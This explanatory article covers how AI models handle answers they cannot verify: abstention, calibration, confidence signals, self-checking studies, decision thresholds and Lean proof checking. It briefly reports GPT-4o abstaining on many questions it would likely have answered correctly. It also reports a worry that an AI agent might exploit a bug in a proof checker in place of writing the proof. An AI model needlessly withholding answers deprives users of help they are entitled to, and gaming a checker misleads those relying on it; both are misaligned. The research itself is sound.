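# What an AI system should do when it cannot verify its own answer

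## What does it mean that an AI system cannot verify its answer?

A large language model produces text by predicting which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, law, software and many other subjects. The answers are usually fluent and confident whether or not they are correct, and often neither the model nor anything connected to it can check whether they are. The system can then give the answer anyway, add a warning, refer the question to someone better able to answer it, or withhold the answer. Researchers study this choice mostly under the names abstention and selective prediction.

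### How a model produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its prediction mistakes. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for desirable output. When someone asks a question, the model generates a reply from the information stored in its weights. It doesn't look anything up unless a developer has connected it to a search tool or a database.

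Generation runs word by word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product, in which each word has a probability given all the words before it:

P(w₁w₂…wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

No term in the product measures whether a sentence is true. A model that has learned from mostly true text will produce mostly true sentences about facts that recur often, such as the capitals of countries. But the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" are normally followed by a date, so a freshly pre-trained model will produce one even if his birthday never appeared in its training text.

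Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they commit to an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives two replies to a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A model without such steps answered "sugar cube" and then explained why each line fits, claiming that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the lines before it settled on the coffee bean. The first model's explanation looks like a check, but it is only more of the kind of text that tends to follow an answer.

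Checking is a different task from producing. To produce an answer, a model has to pick one string of words out of very many; to check one, it has to take a single string and sort it as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues connect the two tasks by treating the model as a sorter. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and they count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a high enough probability. For a pre-trained model they then prove that

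error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous replies, and δ is a calibration gap that pre-training tends to make small. With birthdays, 364 wrong dates stand against each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the date never occurred in training, the model can sort true from false no better than a coin toss, an error rate near one half, and the bound pushes its errors in producing dates towards 100%. So producing is the harder task in this sense, but a model that lacks the fact gets no help from checking itself either.

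*Self-verification* is a model's judgement of whether its own answer is correct, made without access to the true answer. These judgements carry some information about correctness, but how much varies. An *external check* is a test that relies on something other than the model, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a source document or a person. Whether one is available depends on the whole system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds web access and other components to a model such as GPT-5, so the same model may be able to check a fact in one product but not in another.

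### Five reasons why a check fails

Sometimes *the model lacks the fact*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. His relatives could confirm the correct date, but the model had no information it could use to check its answer.

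In other cases, no checker exists. If an executive asks why sales fell last spring, the model can offer a well-argued explanation. There presumably was a cause, but nobody can rerun the spring without it to test the explanation. Answers in mathematics and programming are easier to check. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that reasoning systems have made significant progress in formal domains, where each step can be explicitly verified.

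A third difficulty is that *a check exists but the system can't use it*, because it takes too much time or money or because the tool it needs is down. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix a bug when the test suite that would show whether the fix works takes nine hours to run.

A nurse on a night shift might ask a chatbot for the dose of an uncommon drug for an adult with weak kidneys. The dose appeared in the model's training text, and the chatbot readily gives a number that may well be right. But the hospital's drug reference is offline, and the chatbot has no other source to check. The number would look the same on the screen if it were out of date or wrong by a factor of ten. Some systems do have such a source. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering developers versions of its models that can search a medical evidence index and return cited findings, according to Releasebot's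 *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

Other questions *are ambiguously worded or leave out necessary information*. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that call for restraint, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. However much the model knows about prednisone, it can't work out the correct dose until the owner provides the weight.

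Finally, *the question may have no answer*. Nobody can say today what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. Other questions rest on something false. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were each given 200 invented species names and told they could reply "NA" for an unknown species. About a third of the 11,399 replies still placed a non-existent organism in one of the available groups. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. OpenAI later revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarified the treatment of false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

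The reasons an AI system cannot verify an answer call for different remedies. A search may supply a missing fact, and asking the dog owner will supply the weight. More money or patience would make it possible to run the nine-hour test. No search will find the habits of a made-up bacterium. The reasons also overlap. If the nurse had forgotten to mention the patient's kidneys, the chatbot would have lacked both its reference book and a fact about the patient.

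*Know Your Limits*, the standard survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, sorts the grounds for abstention differently, by whether they lie in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. The first group covers ambiguous, incomplete and unanswerable questions, the second covers low confidence, and the third covers harmful requests and requests for the model's personal opinions. Each group has a score between 0 and 1, for how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the question and reply accord with human values. If any score is 0, the system abstains fully, and if all are 1, it answers. Otherwise, the system combines the scores using a rule its designer chooses, and it may abstain in part. This scheme is useful, but it has no separate category for the lack of a way to check the answer, or for the resources a check would take. The nurse's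 question, for example, is clear, answerable and harmless, and the model may be fairly confident, but it doesn't have the reference book it needs to check its answer.

### Lacking knowledge and refusing harm

The human-values branch of that map concerns a different decision. A chatbot that declines to explain how to build a bomb may have all the relevant facts. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into two main categories. "Cannot" covers, for instance, questions about events after the model's training data ends, and "should not" covers requests that a rule or norm forbids. The two kinds of refusal can sound identical to the user. If the nurse's chatbot replies that it is unable to help with doses, she cannot tell whether it lacks a reliable figure or its developer has barred the subject.

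Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are also related inside the models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might ask how to find someone's phone number, where the person is fictional in one prompt and a real, sensitive target in another. Each of these two prompts has a near-identical twin that the model should answer. The researchers recorded the internal activity of six models at the end of each prompt, then subtracted the twin's activity from that of the prompt to refuse, which gave one "direction" for lack of knowledge and another for safety. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the two directions was about 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they matched best.

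A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also sorted the knowledge cases correctly 80 to 86% of the time, but one trained on knowledge refusals sorted the safety cases correctly only 58 to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues found a related effect in training. Models taught safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost a good deal of general ability, and the reverse order avoided this. The models were small, and the final set of prompts included only those on which all six had behaved as intended, so borderline cases are missing. Still, a developer who trains one kind of refusal should probably test the other afterwards.

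### The possible responses

The chatbot on the ward can respond in four basic ways. It can *answer plainly*, giving the dose and nothing more. It can *flag*, giving the dose and saying how uncertain or unchecked it is. It can *defer*, passing the question to a person or another system that should do better, here the pharmacist on call. Or it can *abstain*, giving no answer and saying so, because it lacks knowledge or evidence.

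These combine easily. The chatbot could give a flagged partial answer with a referral by explaining that weak kidneys often call for a lower dose, giving the figure it has with a warning that it comes from training and is unconfirmed, and asking the nurse to ring the pharmacist before she gives the drug. It could also keep the explanation and the referral but leave out the figure, abstaining only on the point where an error would do the most damage. With the dog, the natural reply is to abstain for now and ask for the weight.

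Researchers use "abstention" more loosely. Wen and colleagues treat it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and they count even "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also count replies that communicate caveats. Anyone comparing abstention rates across studies needs to check first how each one classifies hedged answers, since they may count as abstentions in one study and as ordinary answers in another. The difference also matters to the nurse, because a hedged answer still gives her a number she can act on.

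### Confidence and calibration

The best response depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely the answer is to be right. *Confidence* is a number or phrase that expresses that likelihood. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

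Suppose a model answers 100 dosing questions. It gives 60 of the answers with 90% confidence, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 with 40% confidence, and 16 of those are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, and 70 of its answers are right. A hospital could let staff use the 60 confident answers, accepting 6 errors, and send the other 40 to a pharmacist, who would find 24 errors.

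A second model gives the same 100 answers and attaches 70% confidence to every one. It is also perfectly calibrated, because 70 of them are right. But since every answer has the same confidence, the hospital can't use it to choose which answers to check. It must either accept them all, including 30 errors, or check them all. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, which averages the gap between stated confidence and actual success. A constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings that error to zero.

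The second model lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The second model, whose confidence is always 70%, scores 0.5, no better than chance, while the first model scores about 0.79.

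*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out that a model can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being calibrated. A model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one would separate them perfectly, but anyone who took the 90% at face value would be badly misled.

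Knowing a lot doesn't guarantee good calibration or discrimination. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% of the questions right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.103. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and it improves with both calibration and discrimination. The benchmark's single human tester got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, close to the best model's.

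A method can score well on both properties without examining the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each, in which one confidence estimator used only the difficulty of the question. It achieved perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83, because answers to easy questions are more often right than answers to hard ones. But it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence, whether they were right or wrong. The nurse could learn from such a score how often the chatbot gets dosing questions like this one right, but not whether the dose on her screen is wrong.

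## How well can a model check its own answer?

The nurse needs a score that falls when the dose on her screen is wrong. Because the reference book is offline, the score has to come from the model. Researchers commonly get one in four ways, all of which measure something that usually correlates with correctness and fail in cases where it doesn't.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The cheapest source is the model's *token probabilities*, which it computes anyway as it writes. A token is a word or part of a word. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, turns these into confidence scores for multiple-choice questions. If an answer option a consists of the tokens t₁ to t_L, its score for the question q is

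s(a) = log p(t₁ | q) + log p(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log p(t_L | q, t₁, …, t_L₋₁)

The model picks the option with the highest score. Its confidence is that option's share of the total over all K options:

confidence = exp(s(a)) / [exp(s(a₁)) + … + exp(s(a_K))]

Phalod calls this measure LL-SUM. A variant, LL-AVG, divides each score by the number of tokens so that length alone doesn't lower an option's score.

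Token probabilities measure how expected a piece of text is, so a common mistake gets a high probability. The raw probabilities can also be far too extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in OpenAI's GPT-4o by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant of 4.1 gave the best calibration. Many companies don't release token probabilities for their commercial models.

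*P(True)* takes one more pass through the model. The developer shows the model the question and its own answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, True or False. The developer then ignores the word that comes out and reads the probabilities behind it:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, credit Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with the method of asking a model to judge its own answer. Its weakness is that the same weights produce both the answer and the judgment. If the training text has linked a drug to a wrong dose, that link is still there when the model judges the dose.

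*Stated confidence* needs no access to the model's internals, because the user just asks for a number or a phrase. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models this way, requiring an answer from A to D and a probability from 0% to 100%. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367. Nearly all of that model's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. A stated probability is itself generated text, so it may reflect the wording of the request as well as any internal estimate.

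The remaining method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness switched on, and see whether the answers agree. Since "50 mg" and "fifty milligrams" are the same dose, *semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning before it measures their spread. Tan and colleagues put two answers in one group when each implies the other. If a share pₖ of the samples lands in group k, then in the simplest version

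H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If a model answers the same dosing question ten times, the entropy H of its answers is 0 when all ten doses match, 0.69 when they split evenly between two doses, and 2.30 when all ten differ. This check would have flagged the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave in three attempts, but it would miss a wrong dose repeated ten times.

### Whether a second look helps

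We can compare these signals using AUROC, the ranking score from the previous section. Suppose a model gives its three right answers confidences of 90, 80 and 40, and its two wrong answers 60 and 30. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and a score below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get higher confidences than right ones.

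Phalod tested whether P(True) beats the token probabilities that come free with the answer. The five models were small, with between about 1 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and each judged its own LL-AVG answers. ARC-Challenge is a set of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The AUROC scores were as follows:

| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: P(True) | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
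|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

If a developer tolerates one wrong answer in ten, Qwen-7B can answer 0.9% of the science questions using LL-AVG and 46.3% using P(True), which has the model check its answer in a second pass. Part of that gain comes from LL-AVG's weak performance, since its AUROC of 0.555 is close to chance. LL-SUM, which needs no second pass, allows the model to answer 33.4%.

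On TruthfulQA, the order reverses. At the same tolerance, Qwen-7B can answer 0.3% of the questions with P(True) and 11.8% with LL-SUM. For TinyLlama, a user who kept only the answers P(True) rated highest would do worse than one who kept answers at random. The wording of the check also matters. When Phalod reworded the request as an audit of the answer, Qwen-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620.

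A natural explanation is that a second look catches slips in reasoning but misses false beliefs learned from the training text. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, because the two question sets differ in several other ways. The experiment also covers only multiple-choice questions, where the model judges one of a few given options. When a chatbot writes a paragraph about a dose, there are many more ways for its check to go wrong.

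### The error that a model repeats

Tan and colleagues tested the same suspicion more directly. They took each wrong answer and had the model answer the question 15 more times. If all 15 new answers meant the same as the original, they called it a self-consistent error. They then built test sets in which the wrong answers were either all of this kind or all of the kind that changes from one attempt to the next, and measured how well each signal separated them from right answers. The ranges below cover four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions:

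| Signal | AUROC when errors vary | AUROC when errors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The probe is a small classifier trained to detect errors from the model's internal activity. The figures here come from probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

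Semantic entropy's performance drops the most when errors repeat. It is the best of the three signals that need no training when errors vary, but falls to about chance level or worse when they repeat. An error that the model repeats every time has an entropy of zero, the most confident score possible. A correct answer can at best tie with it, and ranks lower if the model sometimes gives a different answer. So apart from sampling noise, the AUROC cannot rise above 0.5.

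Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary from one answer to the next became much rarer with size, while errors that repeat stayed about as common or increased slightly. Asking the same question repeatedly therefore reveals a smaller share of a larger model's errors. If many old web pages give a dose that doctors have since lowered, a nurse could ask ten times and get the same outdated figure each time.

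Another model may not share the mistake. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Adding evidence from the larger Llama model's internal activity raised the detection score for one set of Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.879. But different models' errors aren't fully independent. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about past stock-market closing prices. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same items more than twice as often as expected by chance.

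### Producing and checking as separate skills

The *generation–verification gap* is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them. If the two skills improved together, better models would also be better at checking their own answers, without separate work on checking.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics problems and three Qwen2.5 models. The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores each output and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. They gave the second copy equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by approving everything.

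Training the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to solve problems did little to improve its self-checking. Chen and colleagues then had the models judge solutions written by a different model. The smallest model's accuracy was 45.6% before either kind of training, 46.0% after training to solve problems, and 62.3% after training to self-check. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training to solve problems lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training to self-check raised it to 65.7%.

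The copies trained only to judge answers also became good at solving problems. Averaged over six mathematics tests, they scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% from the smallest model to the largest, while the copies trained to solve problems scored 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest judging-trained copy wrote about a quarter as much text as its solving-trained counterpart. A model can hardly judge a long calculation without working through some of it, which probably explains part of the improvement in solving.

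However, the evidence that solving problems and checking answers are separate skills weakens as models get larger. At 7 billion parameters, training a model to solve problems raised its accuracy in judging answers from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% it reached when trained to check its own answers. These results come from three small models, so they don't show whether the gap persists in large ones.

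Models learning new facts, by contrast, can tell a true statement from a false one before they can produce the answer themselves. Davidson and colleagues found this in eight open models that they taught invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used ten paraphrases of each fact and tested the models throughout training. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answer collapsed, while the ability to recognise it faded more slowly.

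Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the facts with new versions. The models soon gave the new answer, but they also confirmed the old one when asked about it. A chatbot could similarly give the nurse this year's dose, then confirm last year's if a colleague asked about it. Real corrections seldom state that the old figure is now wrong, so the training text may contain little that would teach the model to reject it.

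GPT 5.4 was also better at checking answers than producing them. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Extra reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept a score whether it was right or wrong.

Davidson and colleagues separate gaps in recall from gaps in computation, which explains some of their disagreement with Chen and colleagues. The source of the answer being checked also matters. In the basketball test, the researchers supplied the wrong scores. A model's own wrong answer is harder for it to reject, because its weights made that answer the most likely one. The inequality in the previous section, that producing correct answers is harder than sorting them from wrong ones, also assumes errors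 drawn at random. So a model that is good at catching other people's false claims may still be poor at catching its own.

### Whether confidence changes what a model does

Researchers can extract a confidence signal that a model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer. GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 four-option factual questions right. When the researchers added a fifth option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty or subject.

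To test for cause and effect, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity can be inspected. They took the difference between the model's average activity on 25 questions where it leaned strongly towards an answer and on 25 where it leaned weakly. This difference gave them a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding that direction while the model read new questions raised its confidence, and subtracting it lowered its confidence.

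Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when its confidence was pushed down hardest, and on 7.0% when it was pushed up hardest. Accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the extra confidence led Gemma to answer more questions without making it more accurate. About two-thirds of the effect on abstention came from confidence shifting from the abstain option to the real answers, and about a quarter came from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

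The experiment is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but "confidence" may be too simple a name for it. The researchers ranked the questions by the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The direction they found therefore includes some inclination to abstain, and adding or subtracting it would change how often the model abstains even if it carried little information about correctness. In Gemma it did carry little, with an AUROC of 0.62 for calibrated confidence.

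GPT-4o also abstained too often for how confident it was. It gave 637 right answers when it had to answer every question and 300 when it could abstain, so it would probably have been right on most of the 566 questions it declined. This was partly due to the instructions, which warned that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them had one. In a later round, the model was instructed to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Its stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even though it predicted correctness less well than the token probabilities did.

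### Frontier models in 2026

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Results for newer models depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because it appears in several studies.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident, while Llama 4 Maverick was overconfident, averaging 87.5% confidence with 58.3% accuracy. But GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was only 8.5 points higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones, so it was of little help in telling them apart.

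*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that one model, answering research questions as an agent, gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100. Across models from six companies, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring that counted fewer answers as wrong. A user can't work out from either figure how often answers with that much confidence are wrong, because that also depends on how many right answers had the same confidence.

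ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident when it forecast which open mathematics problems it could solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's forecasts for these averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have earned a better Brier score.

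The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with those 17, but would be wrong to expect 13 solutions. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure its ability to check a finished proof. It also chose the problems using its own estimates, which favors problems it overestimated, so the error might have been smaller on a list chosen by someone else.

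Sometimes a model's confidence does not even rank its right answers above its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on recognising a young author's writing. In five of them, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher on the wrong answers. The least accurate model was also the most confident, and it could explain at length how its errors arose. A model's fluent explanation of a mistake is therefore poor evidence that its next answer is correct.

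### What an external check changes

Khaitan and colleagues could count nine solutions because their test did not depend on the model's ratings. They required each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The model had rated five of the nine solved problems below 75%, but their proofs passed the check, so they counted as solved.

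The largest test of this kind began on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared, user-built mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

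The certification covered four points:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several programs, by different people and in different programming languages, checked the exported steps.

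Sutherland (2026) kept a log of the work in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to the log, all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without an error, and Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every step, rejected none of them. The main theorems depended only on three standard axioms.

A proof checker can itself contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. Running several checkers helps, because they are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was used on the Riemann hypothesis.

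Unlike P(True), the kernel's check doesn't use the weights that produced the proof, so the kernel rejects a mistake every time the model repeats it. Anyone with a computer can rerun the check, and neither the fluency of the argument nor the model's confidence affects the result.

The remaining risk is that the statement checked in Lean isn't the theorem the paper claims to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, examines the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 came with Lean code, but in around 38 of those the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw Lean files beside a paper could easily assume so.

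Khaitan and colleagues ran into the same problem. They discarded two of their model's answers because these were correct proofs of badly written questions. One question allowed a quantity to be zero, in which case the equation imposed no real condition. Mathlib lacked the geometry needed for some of the harder problems, so the Lean proofs of those rely on a few assumed geometric facts.

To compare the formal statements with the original conjectures, the team had one model translate the Lean back into English and another look for differences. This caught a missing condition in an early draft that would have made part of a theorem vacuous. The comparison still relies on a model's judgement and is open to the errors described above, but it only has to cover the statements, because the kernel checks the some 13,000 lines of proof.

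## When is answering better than staying silent?

The nurse's chatbot has nothing like Lean's kernel to check its answer. At best it has a probability that the dose is right, and it has to choose a response on that basis. Under decision theory, it should score the possible outcomes of each response, weight each score by how likely the outcome is, and pick the response with the highest average.

### The rule for answering

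Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The penalty λ (lambda) is the number of correct answers it takes to make up for one error. If the answer is right with probability p, answering scores on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0 for certain, so answering is better when p − λ(1 − p) is above 0, which means

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The fraction on the right is the *confidence threshold*. When an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, λ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold rises to 80% when λ is 4 and to 90% when λ is 9. Silence at 98% confidence is justified only if an error is at least 49 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

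Chow derived the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee et al., 2021) states the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct label. The system rejects an input when the most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less.

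This is the same rule with the scores rescaled. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + λ. Dividing both losses by 1 + λ gives an error a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of c = 1/(1 + λ), so the threshold 1 − c equals λ/(1 + λ). For example, c = 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of λ = 4 and a threshold of 80%.

Some recent test designs set scores so that answering is better than abstaining only above a chosen confidence. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because mistakes lose t/(1 − t) points. Putting λ = t/(1 − t) into Chow's rule gives a threshold of exactly t. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Their 2026 paper instead gives 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error, which leads to the same choices. *Can Language Models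 Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −τ for an error, so the average score for answering is p − τ, where p is the probability that the answer is correct.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the general form:

threshold = (score for abstaining − score for an error) / (score for a correct answer − score for an error)

Any scheme that assigns scores to correct answers, abstentions and errors sets a confidence threshold above which answering scores better than abstaining, even if its designer never considered one. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a training reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error sets the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. Many benchmarks give 0 for both errors and abstentions, which sets it at 0%. Ravikumar notes that on MMLU, a test with four options per question,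 a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

The formula can also be used to infer the implied penalty from a system's behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was free to abstain and its instructions gave no threshold, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a calibrated confidence of 77%. A system would behave this way if an error were about 3.3 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

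### Many answers at once

A hospital would also want to know how often the chatbot answers and how often those answers are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the study of the trade-off between the two its current name, *selective classification*. A selective classifier has one part that produces an answer and another that determines whether to release it. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers. *Selective risk* is the average loss on the answers it gives, which for right-or-wrong questions is the share that are wrong.

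The table below shows ten hypothetical answers, sorted from most to least confident. Their confidence averages 70%, and seven of the ten are right. Each row adds one answer to those above it.

| Coverage | Confidence of the added answer | Is it right? | Selective risk | Total score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | Yes | 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 95% | Yes | 0% | 2 |
| 30% | 92% | Yes | 0% | 3 |
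| 40% | 88% | No | 25.0% | −1 |
| 50% | 84% | Yes | 20.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 72% | Yes | 16.7% | 1 |
| 70% | 65% | Yes | 14.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 45% | No | 25.0% | −2 |
| 90% | 35% | Yes | 22.2% | −1 |
| 100% | 27% | No | 30.0% | −5 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the *risk–coverage curve*. In this example, the curve jumps to 25% at the fourth answer, a confident mistake, then falls as correct answers are added. It ends at 30%, the error rate when the system answers everything. The curve is uneven because there are only ten answers. With many questions and a confidence score that ranks them correctly, it would never fall as coverage grew, because each added answer would be at least as likely to be wrong as those before it.

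The *area under the risk–coverage curve* summarizes the curve in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) computes it as the mean of the selective risks at each level of coverage, which is 15.3% here. Lower is better. If all seven correct answers had come before the three wrong ones, the area would have been 6.5%, and a random order would give 30% on average. The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a model can score better than another just by making fewer mistakes.

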